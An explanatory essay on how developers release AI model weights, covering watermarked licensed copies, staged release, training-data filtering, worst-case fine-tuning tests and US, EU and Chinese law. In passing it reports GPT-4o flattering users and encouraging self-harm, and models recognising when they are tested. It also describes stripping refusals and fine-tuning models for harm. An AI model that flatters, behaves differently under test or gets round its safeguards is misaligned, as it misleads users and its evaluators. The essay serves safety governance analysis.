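Larkspur, an imaginary developer, supplies its model to 40 organisations, including Brill, a freight company. Larkspur checks Brill's company registration, confirms that the person signing works there, and asks where Brill will store the weights. Under the contract, Brill may run and fine-tune the model on its own machines but may not pass it on. Brill must report any theft within two days and pay an agreed sum if its copy leaks, even if Brill is not at fault.

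These checks show that Brill exists, but not what it intends to do. A criminal group that bought a small, genuine company could pass them.

Larkspur then assigns each customer a random 100-bit number, writes it into that customer's copy of the weights, and records who received which number. Once Brill has downloaded its copy, Larkspur can't see how Brill uses it.

Five months later, a thief copies Brill's fine-tuned version from a contractor's laptop and posts it on a file-sharing site. Larkspur finds out eleven days after that, when someone mentions the file on a forum. If the thief had kept the file or sold it privately, Larkspur would probably never have known there was a stolen copy to trace.

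Larkspur downloads the file and compares the weights with its original to confirm that one derives from the other. It then reads the number. Fine-tuning has damaged a few bits, but 88 of the 100 still match Brill's number. The next closest customer's number matches in only 61. The chance that an unmarked file would match any of the 40 numbers this closely is less than one in a trillion. If the thief had offered the model as an online service instead of posting the file, Larkspur could not have read the number.

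The contract makes Brill responsible for its copy, even though the match does not identify the thief. Larkspur claims the agreed sum from Brill, refuses to supply it with the next model, and asks the site to remove the file. The site may agree, though it might not be legally required to if copyright does not protect the weights. By then 9,000 people have downloaded the file, and Larkspur has no contract with any of them.

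After the leak, the mark can't distinguish between the people who have the model. All 9,000 copies contain Brill's number, so if somebody uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the mark will lead back to Brill. Tracing still identifies the source of the first leak and gives the other 39 customers a reason to be careful.

Each extra customer also gives thieves another place to steal the weights. If each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 55 per cent. With five customers it would be about 10 per cent, and with 400 a leak would be nearly certain. Larkspur should therefore release a model this way only if it could tolerate a leak. The arrangement suits a model that is commercially valuable but not very dangerous, or a handful of customers with excellent security.

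Honest customers give up more than iTunes customers did. A university that fine-tuned Larkspur's model could publish its results but not the model, so other researchers could not check its work without registering too. A student or a small charity might not qualify for a copy at all, whereas Apple sold songs to anyone who could pay.

### Waiting for stronger models

A developer could instead offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. The delay gives defenders time to fix flaws the model can find, and the developer can record how people try to misuse the model. If the developer offers fine-tuning during this period, it can also learn what people want to change about the model. It can then improve the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

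How much safer a delayed release is depends on what the developer waits for. If it waits until an equally capable open model exists, its own release adds little risk, as with Jobs's argument about CDs. If it waits only until it has a better model to sell, its old model may still be the most capable one anyone can download. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so a leading developer might have to wait that long or longer for one to catch up, though it would still earn money from hosted access in the meantime.

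Z.AI followed a shorter version of this plan with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer the chance to stop but doesn't ensure that it will, and the outside tests described earlier still found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits.

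Two groups have suggested rules for deciding how openly to release a model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. They would allow full release if the risk stays acceptable even after someone maliciously modifies the model, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable, and no release if the model crosses a red line, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. They also want stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's safeguards can reduce the risk.

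Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

### Publishing at once

Immediate release under a permissive licence is best for most honest users. They can keep the model for as long as they like, run it on private data, change it and share the result. But the developer gets no usage logs and can't revoke anyone's access.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. Even honest users of an open-weight model get a correction only if they hear about it and install it.

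With this arrangement, nearly everything a developer can do about safety has to happen before release.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Developers can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering material on topics such as biological weapons out of the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. These models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. By comparison, Casper and colleagues report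 that the best safeguards added after training withstood several hundred steps when other researchers tried to defeat them.

The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. The models could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A filtered model is therefore less helpful to a novice who doesn't know what to look up, but may still help someone who already has the right documents. Requiring 10,000 training steps is also a limited barrier, since Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable material to train on.

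Filtering training data has produced lasting gaps when researchers removed a broad field of science or engineering, but not when they removed a narrow topic or tried to change a general tendency, such as rudeness. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, and its own researchers found the filter ineffective. Computer security is especially hard to filter because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

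Removing dangerous material from a model's training can have only a limited effect. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Although the removal made the release less dangerous, anyone who downloaded the weights still got a much better hacking tool than the previous model.

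Modular training might let a developer avoid choosing between a safe model and a knowledgeable one. Researchers at Anthropic and at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, have worked on this idea. The developer trains a single model that stores what it learns about a dangerous subject in a separate set of weights. The developer can then release the model without those weights and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted customers. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale, so no developer should yet rely on it for a leading model.

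### Testing the most dangerous version

Testing a model in its intended use can make an open release look safer than it is. The developer also needs to know what the model could do after someone removes its refusals and trains it for harm. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between the original and modified versions widens as models get larger.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes such a test, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its own threshold for high risk, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

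The comparison with existing open models matters most because it directly measures how much risk the release adds. The comparison with o3 is less relevant, since OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off. OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, but it published its method, so others could criticise both the judgement and the threshold.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release. Z.AI later evaluated GLM-5.3 with outside partners, which OpenAI's critics might prefer, but Tse and colleagues do not mention any attempt to retrain the model for harm.

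A good result is also reliable only for a limited time, because attackers may later have better tools or training data than the testers did, and leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the methods, the tools a model can use or its release plan. A worrying result found after publication can warn people but can't prevent the release.

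### American rules

Current and proposed rules in the United States, the European Union and China mostly treat published weights more leniently than weights supplied privately. A developer that supplied registered copies in order to trace them could therefore face more legal duties than one that published the weights and gave up tracing.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to set up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

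Open models may escape this review altogether. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the guidelines exempted open-weight models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for cheaper open models, which could be quite a different rule. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

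Export law also favours publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded publicly released ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on a different power, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this power covers hosted access, because users never receive the weights. Handing over the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which could protect a public release but not Larkspur's private deliveries. A similar order could stop Larkspur from supplying a customer abroad or from letting a foreign employee of an American customer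 handle the weights.

Congress may go further. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

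### Are weights speech?

Any American law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something until an official approves it.

The challengers would rely on cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued because he needed the government's permission to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion, but other judges adopted its reasoning.

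One of those later cases, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program's source code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights have an even weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert can't learn much by reading billions of numbers, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them. He accepts that a ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, but replies that most of them use hosted models and don't need the weights. That reply is weaker for a hospital that can't send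 patients' records to an outside company.

Others are less sure this settles the matter. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still consider restrictions on open release a form of prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That could mean clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a bill that would restrict weights only when the developer can't certify that a model is reasonably safe from causing mass casualties or similar harm. Such a narrow law has a much better chance in court than a general ban on publishing weights.

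### European and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act (2024) exempts developers of open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. To qualify, the developer must make the weights public under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model. Larkspur's registered copies would meet neither condition. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that require large commercial users to get a separate agreement, such as those for Llama 3.2 and Kimi K3.

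The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing them a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning users about risks, because developers can't easily monitor open models. Someone whose modifications significantly change a model's abilities or risks can become subject to the legal duties of its provider.

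China has let its companies publish leading models, though it could stop them. In August, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

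The exemption would protect people who share weights that a Chinese company has already published. A company publishing a new model might still need the simplified licence, which the government could refuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.
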